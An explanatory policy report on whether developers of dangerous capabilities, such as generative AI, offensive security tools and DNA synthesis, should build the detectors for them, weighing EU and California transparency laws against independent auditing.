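# Should the developers of a dangerous capability also build its detector?

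## What a detector is and who could build it

A detector is any tool or test that reveals a dangerous capability, its use or its products. Examples include programs that flag AI-generated video, antivirus scanners, the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders before shipping, and tests of whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should build detectors. The developer, meaning the organisation that creates or sells the capability, knows the most about it and often has the most to lose from a bad result. An independent party does not own, sell or profit from the capability, and its income does not depend on the result, but it can use only the information available from outside.

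*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a law requiring organisations to demonstrate a reliable detector for a generative AI model's output before releasing the model to the public. The US government took a different approach to synthetic DNA in November 2026, with manufacturers screening orders and a federal standards agency testing the screening software.

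Knott and colleagues preferred the word "detector" to "classifier" because a classifier labels a whole item, while the tool they wanted could pick out the machine-made parts of a longer text or a large image. They had only AI-generated content in mind. The word fits equally well in computer security, biology and the testing of AI models, although what the detector looks for and who the developer is vary by field.

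### Four forms of detector

Deepfake detectors examine a finished image, recording or text and estimate whether a machine made it. The developer in this case is the company behind the generator. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) divides the methods into four types. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its output for a matching detector to read. Provenance records attach information about origin to the file. Retrieval systems store everything a model produces and compare new items with it. Post-hoc detectors are machine-learning models that search the content for statistical traces. Anyone with a collection of real and fake images can attempt a post-hoc detector, but a watermark or a store of outputs needs the developer's cooperation. Knott and colleagues call such changes to the generator "instrumenting" it. Many applications run on a few large models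 that other companies supply. Knott and colleagues would place the duty to provide a detector on the supplier of the underlying model, since that detector would also work on the applications' output.

Malware scanners look for tools. People who write malware will never build the scanner that catches it, so the question concerns other companies, such as those that sell offensive security tools for legitimate use. Cobalt Strike, for example, lets security professionals simulate attacks on a client's network, and criminals have stolen and altered older versions of it. Microsoft counted attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with these copies over two years. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, searches for them with Microsoft and a health-sector security association. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies observed in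 the wild fell by 80% in two years. This is the seller's own figure, and it covers only the copies that somebody noticed.

Outsiders contributed to this work from early on. According to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, the release notes for a January 2019 version of Cobalt Strike mentioned removing an extra space from its web responses. The next month Strategic Cyber, the maker at the time, published several ways to recognise Cobalt Strike servers. Researchers at the Dutch firm Fox-IT published the exact anomaly, which Strategic Cyber had not spelled out.

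Sellers of spyware are a harder case, because customers pay for a product that stays hidden. Detection falls instead to independent laboratories and to platform owners such as Apple, Google and Meta. A platform owner is in much the same position as a developer, even though it did not create the spyware, because it created the system that the spyware breaks into, it holds records that nobody else has, and every infection it announces reflects on its own product. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) describes how WhatsApp, the company's messaging service, investigated reports from users, disrupted attempts linked to the spyware firm NSO Group to lure people to malicious websites, and published the web addresses so that others could check for them.

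AI laboratories have recently joined this group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model then closed to the public, to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. The same skill would help an attacker, so in this case the dangerous capability and the defensive tool are one model, and the laboratory that trained it decides who may use it first.

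DNA-order screening looks for precursors. It compares the ordered sequence with known hazards and checks that the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations began working to prevent misuse after researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. By the middle of the decade, these organisations had written screening software that gene-synthesis companies could use voluntarily. The obvious developers are DNA manufacturers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

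In biology, developers also include the makers of biological design models, which are AI systems that propose new proteins or DNA sequences. A manufacturer may be unable to confirm that such a design is safe to make. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes one response, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept from September 2026 marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, and a manufacturer with the right key can check for the mark. The mark is reassuring only if the design tool has other safeguards against misuse, and its absence does not show that a sequence is dangerous. Few makers of design models have done even this much. NTI finds almost no equivalent in this field of the evaluations and adversarial tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their general-purpose models.

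Dangerous-capability evaluations test for the capability itself, ideally before anyone has misused it. The developer is the AI laboratory, and the detector is a set of tasks that a model can complete only if it has the capability. For instance, the UK government's AI Security Institute uses simulated multistep cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations.

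### Five tasks inside "building the detector"

"Who builds the detector?" sounds like a question about one job, but different parties can hold each of these tasks:

1. supplying inside access, which is whatever only the developer has unless it shares it, such as a model's weights (its learned parameters), training records, usage logs and unreleased versions;
2. building the tool;
3. running it;
4. testing how well it works;
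5. publishing the result or acting on it.

Spyware detection on Android phones shows why it helps to separate supplying access, building the detector and running it. For years, civil society investigators relied on logs that Google had designed for other purposes and that phones soon overwrote. People often ask for help months or years after a suspected attack, when the traces may be gone. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) describes an alternative that Google launched in May 2026 after consulting Amnesty for a year. When the user turns the feature on, the phone records security events, encrypts them with a key that the user holds and stores them in the user's Google account, where Google cannot read them. Google supplies the inside access, Amnesty builds the software that checks the logs for known signs of spyware, and investigators run it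 on logs that the owner chooses to share. The arrangement still depends heavily on Google. At launch the feature worked only on Google's own Pixel phones, and no outside tool can recover events from before the user turned it on.

Under the new US policy on DNA orders, suppliers run the detector and a federal agency tests it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, though they need not build it themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and try to defeat the screeners in tests. Flagged orders go to federal authorities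 such as the FBI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the industry of third-party screening firms. It also lists regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator towards the interests of the firms it oversees, among the policy's challenges, so some doubts about the testing remain even when a public body does it.

Even where developers build the detectors, someone else may run them. Someone with a suspicious image does not want to try every AI company's detector in turn, so Knott and colleagues envisage a single service that queries them all. They leave open whether a commercial firm, a nonprofit, an international regulator or the AI companies themselves should run it.

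In terms of the five tasks, the three possible arrangements look like this:

| Task | The developer builds the detector | Independent parties build it | The work is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying inside access | Access stays within the company | None, or only what any customer can get | The developer shares it on agreed or legal terms |
| Building the tool | Developer | Independent party | Either, or both together |
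| Running it | Developer | Independent party | Whoever meets the suspect item, such as a platform or DNA manufacturer |
| Testing how well it works | Developer | Independent party | Independent party or public body |
| Publishing or acting on the result | Developer | Independent party | Depends on the field, often a public authority |

Real cases seldom fit one arrangement exactly. An AI company that watermarks its images and keeps the detector to itself fits the first arrangement, but it moves towards the third once it lets outsiders measure the detector's error rate. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff, also fits the third.

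### How to tell whether a detector works

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of its targets that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of everything else that it flags. Neither number gives the probability that a particular flag is right, because that also depends on how common the targets are.

Take 1,000,000 images, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. A detector with a 99% true positive rate flags 9,900 of the fakes and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 990,000 genuine images, which is another 9,900. Half of its 19,800 flags are wrong, although "99% accurate" would be a fair description of it. In general, where p is the share of items that are fake, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

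share of flags that are right = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

A detector's alarms quickly become less reliable as its target gets rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. When one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are correct. That share falls to 8.3% at one in a thousand and 0.9% at one in ten thousand. In the one-in-a-thousand case, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the share from 8.3% to 47.4%, while stopping every attack with the false positive rate still at 1% raises it only to about 9%. For rare dangers, a developer or outsider trying to make a detector more useful should usually work on reducing false alarms first.

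The example's 1% share of fakes is realistic. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) treats it as plausible for synthetic images in a general stream of content. At that share, about 57% of one detector's flags were right, compared with 13% for a combination of several detectors that raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. The example's 1% false positive rate is much more generous to the detector. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested deepfake detectors on genuine smartphone photographs. With the alarm threshold set using fakes from an older generation of image models, several detectors wrongly flagged 11% of the photographs or fewer. When the researchers reset the threshold using modern fakes, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. The rate for UnivFD, which they judged the most deployable, rose from 0.2% to 39.1%. On the million images above, a 39.1% rate would mean about 387,000 false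 alarms, and even if UnivFD caught every fake, only about one flag in forty would be right. Whoever chooses the test material can therefore make the same detector look excellent or useless, which is a strong reason to ask who does the testing.

How much error is tolerable depends on what happens after a detector flags something. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for spam filtering or education. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score may be good enough to decide which items a person should review first but far too weak to support a public accusation.

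Published figures often measure only false alarms or only misses. By May 2026, six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software and found 90.6% of them valid. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. Errors are harder to measure in evaluations of AI models, because a laboratory releases only a handful of models a year, which leaves few cases to count. A model that fails a test may also lack the ability or may simply need better prompting.

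### Incentives, information, conflict of interest and speed

This report compares the arrangements on four measures. The first is incentives, meaning whether a party has reason to build a good detector and keep it working. For example, NTI observes that a DNA supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening under the new US policy. Such a supplier also competes with firms that skip screening. The second measure is information, meaning what each party can see. Jia and colleagues note that two people can look at the same pixels and reach different conclusions when only one of them can verify the file's history.

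Conflict of interest differs from weak incentives. A company may strongly want a detector and still prefer that it give a particular answer or that its measured error rate be low. An outside tester who depends on the company for income or access can come to share these preferences.

The response time to a new threat runs from its appearance until somebody acts on a detection, so a quick developer or laboratory may not be enough. Fortra says it takes on average less than a week in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide, to take down an unauthorised copy of Cobalt Strike after detecting it. Project Glasswing found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them. By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

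## The case for making developers build the detector

The most detailed argument for giving developers the job concerns AI-generated content. Knott and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, made it in 2023 as a proposal for legislation. It has four steps:

1. As generators improve, it becomes harder to recognise their output from the content alone.
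2. A reliable detector therefore needs an instrumented generator, one that watermarks or logs its output.
3. Only the developer can instrument its generator.
4. The law should therefore make the developer demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing the generator, and offer that detector free to the public afterwards.

The proposal covers models meant for public use, not those a company builds for one client's internal use. It uses food labelling as an analogy. Shoppers have no general right to know what is in their food, but in particular cases their need is strong enough to justify making the producer supply the information. A teacher marking an essay or an employer checking a contractor's report has a similar need to know whether a person wrote it. Some laws already require people who share AI-generated content to label it, but readers can't count on those people to comply.

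### Whether detection needs the developer's help

A generator learns to imitate its training material, so as it improves, fewer patterns separate its output from real content. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, add that a successful detector can make the next one harder to build. Once somebody finds a measurable difference between real and generated content, a developer can train a new generator to remove it.

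Outsiders do sometimes succeed despite this trend. The 2024 paper calls some independent methods for spotting images from the generator Stable Diffusion "impressively reliable" and predicts more such successes from time to time. But these successes may not last. In the *LAION-Mobile* tests, false alarms rose sharply once the researchers set the detectors' thresholds using modern fakes. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts and published by the European Commission in June 2026, also treats detectors that work from the content alone as too immature to meet the EU's legal standard. So an outsider can build a good detector for today's generators but has to keep rebuilding it as new generators appear.

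Besides watermarks, Knott and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which the detector searches the company's private log of its model's output, and they think this method deserves more attention. Rewording a text can destroy its watermark, but searching the log seems more likely to find the original. The drawback is privacy, because the log holds everything users have generated. Under the EU Code, logging is optional and cannot satisfy the requirements by itself, and users must be able to control what the company stores and for how long.

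Watermarks have weaknesses too, even though Google DeepMind has reported true positive rates as high as 95% for one used on text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, warns that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can strip a watermark fairly easily. People can also forge a watermark by feeding a genuine photograph into a generator that returns it unaltered except for the watermark, so that the detector reports a real event as fake. A low false positive rate on ordinary photographs does not protect against this. Instrumenting the generator may therefore be necessary for reliable detection, but it does not guarantee it.

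The developer also has information that outsiders cannot reconstruct from the finished item. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to tidy it up, outside detectors struggle with the mixture, but the developer can check the prompts and leave out the watermark if the student did most of the work. A 2025 restatement of the proposal on the OECD's AI policy site, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, describes generator companies as the only ones able to report how much of an item a person contributed. That goes too far, because the prompts show what the student pasted in but not whether the student copied it from a different chatbot. Using the prompts this way would also let the developer decide how much human work is needed for a text to count as human-written.

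An alternative is to authenticate genuine content. A camera could attach a signed record of when and where it took a picture, and readers could be wary of pictures without one. No generator would need a watermark. Knott and colleagues (2024) support this approach as an addition to detectors but doubt that it could replace them, because copying a file can remove the record and it would be hard to equip every device that handles content.

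### Whether only the developer can instrument a generator

The developer has to install the watermark, because nobody can watermark a generator's output without the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. But the developer can use a watermark that someone else designed. The European Commission's Code allows a company to add the watermark while the model is generating an image or afterwards, and to use technology from the maker of the underlying model or from a specialist firm.

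Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are the biggest difficulty for the proposal. A user who runs a copy can delete the code that adds the watermark. Knott and colleagues offer several answers. Most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, so if those comply at first release and their licences require later versions to comply, many of the others may comply too. Developers might be able to disguise the watermarking code so that it is hard to remove. Regulators will also notice any open model that attracts many users. Knott and colleagues concede that small groups, including state-sponsored ones, will ignore the rule, and they leave those groups to ordinary policing.

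These answers work best for the users least likely to cause harm. A hobbyist who downloads a popular model will probably keep its default settings, while someone running a fraud has every reason to remove the watermark. By 2024 the group was recommending a much stronger remedy, regulation to stop developers from releasing the weights of new frontier models, the most capable ones. That would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would also take away the benefits of open models to protect a detection scheme. By contrast, under the EU Code, providers of open-source models need only mention in their documentation that users should not remove the markings.

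### Cost, evasion and combining the detectors

To address the cost, Knott and colleagues suggest that companies could offer the detector free and earn money from advertising, smaller firms could build on open-source detectors, and governments could pay for research. They also point to the burden of having no detector, such as the extra hours that teachers spend checking work.

They argue that developers also have selfish reasons to cooperate. A model that trains indiscriminately on AI-generated material can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse, so developers want to filter such material out of their training data. The 2024 paper adds that a company can measure the uptake of its product by finding its own output online. These are good reasons to have a detector, but not to give it to the public. OpenAI, for example, has tested a text watermark internally without releasing it. A company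 that wants clean training data must also recognise its competitors' output, which a detector for its own watermark cannot do. The risk of model collapse therefore gives companies more reason to share detectors with one another than to offer them to everyone.

The proposal assumes that people will keep finding ways around any detector. Search engines have dealt with a similar problem for years, as websites keep trying to manipulate their rankings. Rather than write a fixed technical standard into the law, the proposal would require the developer to show that its detector works against the evasion methods known at the time. The EU's AI Act follows this approach by tying the duty to the state of the art, but it also limits the duty to what is technically feasible. This means the developer's legal obligation shrinks if evaders get ahead, which is when the public most needs a better detector.

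If every developer builds its own detector, someone also has to combine them. Knott and colleagues think that covering the most popular generators would be enough, because a few systems are likely to dominate the market. Even so, false alarms add up. If a service runs n detectors, each with the same false positive rate (FPR), and their errors are independent, then:

share of genuine items that at least one detector flags = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

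With ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, the service would wrongly flag about 9.6% of them. To bring the total down to 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Each developer could truthfully report a low error rate even if the combined service were too unreliable to use. Somebody therefore has to test the combined service, in addition to setting a standard for individual detectors.

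### Who should pay and who should do the work

The economics of accident law offers another reason to put the burden on developers. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to weigh the price of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. An AI company is a strong candidate because it can watermark every image at the source, whereas outsiders have to infer the origin of whatever images reach them.

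In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell asked whether the law should make people pay for the harm they cause (liability) or tell them in advance what precautions to take (regulation). He argued that liability works better when the people running a risky activity know more about it than a regulator does, because they can choose the precautions themselves. Regulation works better when those people could not afford to pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

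The developer of a generative AI model knows it better than any regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. But someone deceived by a fake video usually can't tell which company's model made it, and so has nobody to sue. A detector that identified the model would help, but it would also give victims evidence against the model's developer, so fear of liability could discourage the developer from building a good one. This is a reason to require detectors by law instead of relying on lawsuits to encourage them.

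The economic argument supports making the developer pay, but it doesn't show that the developer should do the work. Suppose a detector would prevent $10 million of fraud a year. The developer could build it for $1 million, and an outsider without the developer's inside information could build it for $4 million. Calabresi's principle puts the cost on the developer. Now suppose a specialist firm could build it for $600,000 if the developer shared that information. The developer should still pay, but it should hire the specialist. It could also pay into a fund that all the firms in the industry contribute to, and let someone else choose the builder.

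The developer is also not the cheapest cost avoider for every part of the job. A social media company can scan each post as it arrives, which no AI company can do. The 2024 paper proposes requiring social media companies to use reliable detectors once these exist, on the grounds that such companies have less commercial reason than newspapers to be trusted sources of information.

Knott and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. If its premises are true, the developer must supply inside access and instrument the generator. They don't establish who should write the program that reads the watermark, let alone who should test it. The proposal requires a test on human-made and AI-generated items that the detector did not see in training, and it leaves the acceptable error rates to those who interpret the law. It does not name a tester, so a company could "demonstrate" a reliable detector using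 examples that it picked itself.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and ensure that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

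The 2025 restatement presents this article as the group's argument turned into law. The group's influence is plausible, but unlike its proposal, the article does not explicitly require anyone to demonstrate a detector before release. It also puts the duty on the provider of the finished AI system, while Knott and colleagues wanted to put it on the maker of the underlying model.

The European Commission's Code of Practice comes closer to the original idea. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the proposal, was a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the rules for providers. Companies that sign the Code agree to mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

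Signatories must also offer a detection solution, which can be an online service, a downloadable program or a published specification that lets anyone build a detector. It must be free, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes a late exception that lets providers with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users a reasonable fee. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free, unlimited access. A company that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one can read the company's old markings. If it closes down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. This matters because fakes can keep circulating after the company that made the generator has closed.

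Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and can choose from four options:

- a standard connection through which one service can send a query to the right company's detector;
- a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of providers and open to others;
- another method that achieves a comparable result.

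The signpost avoids the false alarms that accumulate across many detectors, because a user needs to run only the detector it names. It helps only while it is intact, and the other options may still involve many detectors.

The Code is weaker on testing. Providers must test their detectors before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards, using samples that include content from other sources. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own. They may invite independent experts but don't have to, although authorities can demand providers' documentation and access to the tools. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, identifies the missing benchmarks and uncertain enforcement as unresolved problems. Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but a regulator will struggle to prove that a detector is inadequate when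 each company has measured its own in a different way.

Companies must comply with Article 50(2) even if they don't sign the Code, which is voluntary. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, and a later EU law, the Digital Omnibus Regulation, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Freshfields. That grace period has ended, so the duty applies to both old and new systems. Companies that did not sign the Code must show in some other way that their output is detectable.

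### California

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942), passed in 2024, required providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden information about origin into their output and offer a free public "AI detection tool". An earlier draft would have required a tool that could determine how much of a text, image, video or sound the provider's system had generated, but the final version left out text. The act did not make the tool a condition of releasing the generator.

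Providers had a long time to prepare. According to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025), a second law, AB 853, moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Shortly before the Act took effect, its author, state senator Josh Becker, told KQED that from that day anyone would be able to use a verifier to check whether an image, video or audio file was AI-generated.

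The tools that appeared fell well short of that promise. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies whose traffic appeared to exceed California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the test images from the company's own generator. These detectors had the easiest possible task, since each company knew exactly how it had marked its images.

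Gonzalez, reporting the findings in Compliance Week, says the missing tools appear to violate both California and EU law. The EU claim is doubtful for older systems, which still had four months to comply. California's duty was already in force, so the results are a fair early test of what happens when a law requires developers to build detectors. Most of these companies missed the deadline, as far as outsiders could see, and their generators stayed on the market. Under the rule that Knott and colleagues proposed, a new model without a working detector could not have gone on sale. California relies on penalties after the fact. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes these as significant, but only public authorities can seek them, and members of the public cannot sue.

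Less than two months later, the state rewrote the Act through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once. The new law replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", which must still let people assess whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or recording. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists many requirements that carry over, including free access and the collection of user feedback. The new name better describes what such a tool usually does, which is to look for information that the generator put into the file. If somebody has removed that information, the tool may find nothing, so an empty result does not show that an image is real. The EU Code has the same limit, since it requires detectors for markings and makes other kinds optional.

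SB 1000 also lets a provider send its users to someone else's tool if that tool complies with the Act, can read the provider's hidden disclosures and is easy to find from within the provider's own product (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The EU Code similarly accepts third-party detectors as long as the provider remains responsible for the result. Both keep Knott and colleagues' least disputable claim, that the company controlling the generator must mark its output, but drop the assumption that it must also build the detector. Shared standards make this possible, because when a company marks its images in a standard way, someone else can read the marks.

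SB 1000 has removed the million-user threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California has to provide a verification tool. A small developer may be able to afford one only by relying on another organisation's, which makes that option more important. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

The law also limits how far a developer must police other companies. If a developer knows that a licensee has altered its model so that the model no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. It doesn't have to look for violations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the technology industry group TechNet objected that an earlier version of the bill still left model developers to police their customers.

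From 1 January 2027, the Act will place duties on large online platforms and on websites that offer generative models for download, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports. Makers of cameras and other recording devices will follow in 2028. The download sites are particularly important for open-weight models because a regulator can find a site that hosts thousands of modified copies much more easily than the people who made them.

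## The case for leaving the detector to independent parties

Many AI companies missed California's deadline, and lack of information cannot explain why. People who want independent parties to build detectors attribute this to what a developer stands to lose from a good detector. They also argue that a developer looks for the dangers it has already thought of, that outsiders cannot trust a result they cannot check, and that a company that sells both a danger and its remedy profits from the danger.

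Two of the fullest recent statements of this case concern frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts to verify companies' safety claims using deep but secure access to confidential information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to license, fund and supervise such experts. Many of the papers' authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business if governments took this advice.

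### What a developer gains from finding little

A developer pays to build and run a detector, and may lose more money if it works, because a bad result can delay a product, put off customers or help someone sue. Most of the harm that the detector prevents would have fallen on other people. Developers therefore have a financial reason to avoid bad results, and they are well placed to do so. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier AI companies largely decide what an evaluation covers, who conducts it, who pays and what the public learns. Without falsifying anything, a company can look safe by choosing easier tests or publishing only the good results.

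Sometimes the developer does not regard the finding as a fault. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, describes a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. American's president told Congress that the airline had created the system to gain this advantage.

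Invented figures can illustrate the incentive. A detector costs $5 million to run, loses the developer $20 million in sales (treated here as pure profit) and prevents $100 million of harm, 10% of which the developer would have borne.

| | Developer | Everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the detector | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Lost sales | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Harm prevented | +$10 million | +$100 million |
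| Net result | −$15 million | +$75 million |

The developer gains 10 and loses 25, so it declines to build a detector that would leave everyone together $75 million better off. If H is the harm prevented, s the share of it that the developer would bear, C the running cost and L the lost sales, the developer builds only if:

s × H > C + L

Here s must be more than 25/100, or 25%.

Lost sales matter more than the running cost. Even if a government paid the full $5 million to run the detector, the developer would lose $10 million by offering it. An independent party has no sales to lose and needs only the $5 million, but someone has to fund it because it receives none of the benefit.

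The result also depends on detection driving customers away. A DNA supplier that needs certification to sell to federally funded laboratories gains customers by screening, so L is negative for that supplier. The argument is strongest where buyers dislike the detector or never learn how well it works.

### Whether liability could replace independence

Based on the calculation, a simpler remedy would be to leave the detector with the developer and make the developer pay for more of the harm. If it paid for 30% of the harm instead of 10%, it would gain $5 million by building the detector, so no independent party would be needed to get it built.

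The obstacle is again that victims often cannot tell which company to sue. Suppose the law entitles them to full compensation, but they can trace the harm to the right company in only one case in five. The developer then expects to pay for only 20% of the harm, so it still declines.

A developer can also be rational to fear the evidence that its own detector would create. Suppose misuse causes $150 million of harm without the detector and $50 million with it. Without the detector, the developer pays for 10% of the harm, or $15 million. If the detector's records raise that share to 60%, the developer pays $30 million, and the detector costs it another $25 million in running expenses and lost sales. The detector prevents two-thirds of the harm but leaves the developer $40 million worse off. If an outsider builds the detector, the developer cannot avoid the evidence by choosing not to build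 one. Liability and independent detection may therefore work better together than either does alone.

Liability may also lead a developer to build a detector that isn't very good. Suppose a more sensitive setting would prevent another $20 million of harm but cost the developer $8 million in sales. A developer that pays for 30% of the harm would save only $6 million by changing the setting, so it leaves the detector as it is.

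Kalkar and colleagues instead take from Shavell's 1983 article the lesson that companies may invest too little in understanding or reducing the risks they know best. They conclude that companies should pay for verification without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result.

### Dangers the developer has not thought of

Even a developer with perfect motives can miss things, because its staff test for the misuse they can imagine, in the languages and settings they know, for a limited time before release. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should learn from software security, where outsiders routinely find and report flaws. It recommends standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company it may affect.

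Twitter's experience in 2020 shows that outsiders can find flaws that a company's own staff overlook. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts, Twitter introduced a tool that cropped photographs around the most interesting part. Users soon noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this. The users had no inside access, but there were many of them, and they tried photographs that the company had not.

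Kalkar and colleagues fear that developers will also define which dangers count. They object to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people. This threshold leaves out most of the harm that AI already does. But it is not only developers who favor such a threshold, since a bipartisan bill in Congress uses nearly the same numbers.

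Independent evaluators may not bring a fresh view, either. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, that shared social circles and ideas about risk could create a "monoculture". An annual audit by one firm from this pool may therefore uncover fewer unexpected dangers than the open reporting that Longpre and colleagues propose.

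### Results that outsiders cannot check

Even if a developer overcame its incentives, tested imaginatively and reported everything truthfully, outsiders would have no way to tell it apart from a developer that had done none of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem, because some of the important details are legitimately secret and others need expert interpretation. This also hurts careful developers, since customers and insurers can't reward caution they can't see.

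This may help explain why some developers want outside checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the power to block unsafe releases.

The strength of an outside check depends on what the outsider can see. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Level 1 describes the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers aim for level 2 in the near term, with auditors getting more confidential access and relying less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

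This difficulty affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones. An outsider who makes a model produce dangerous instructions can show other experts how to repeat the test, but a report that the model is safe requires people to believe that a better-informed tester would not have found a problem either. For that reason, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to return "insufficient evidence", so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

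The argument is strong for independent testing but weaker for leaving the whole job to outsiders, who need the developer's cooperation to give a convincing clean result.

### Selling both the danger and the remedy

A developer that sells only the dangerous product is tempted to play down the danger, but one that also sells protection is tempted to find more danger, or describe it more dramatically, to attract customers for the remedy. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses a similar conflict in financial auditing by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise forbid AI evaluators to sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate.

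AI developers have begun to invest in defences against AI misuse. In 2025 OpenAI's startup fund co-led an investment in Adaptive Security, which uses simulated AI-generated calls and messages to train employees to resist real ones. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected partners use, for defensive purposes, a model whose capabilities would also help attackers.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His complaint was about regulation rather than products, but it rested on the same suspicion that a company can profit from alarm. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's frontier AI law. This reasonably answered the charge of trying to burden small competitors.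 Anthropic still has a commercial interest in how people perceive the danger, though such an interest does not make a warning false.

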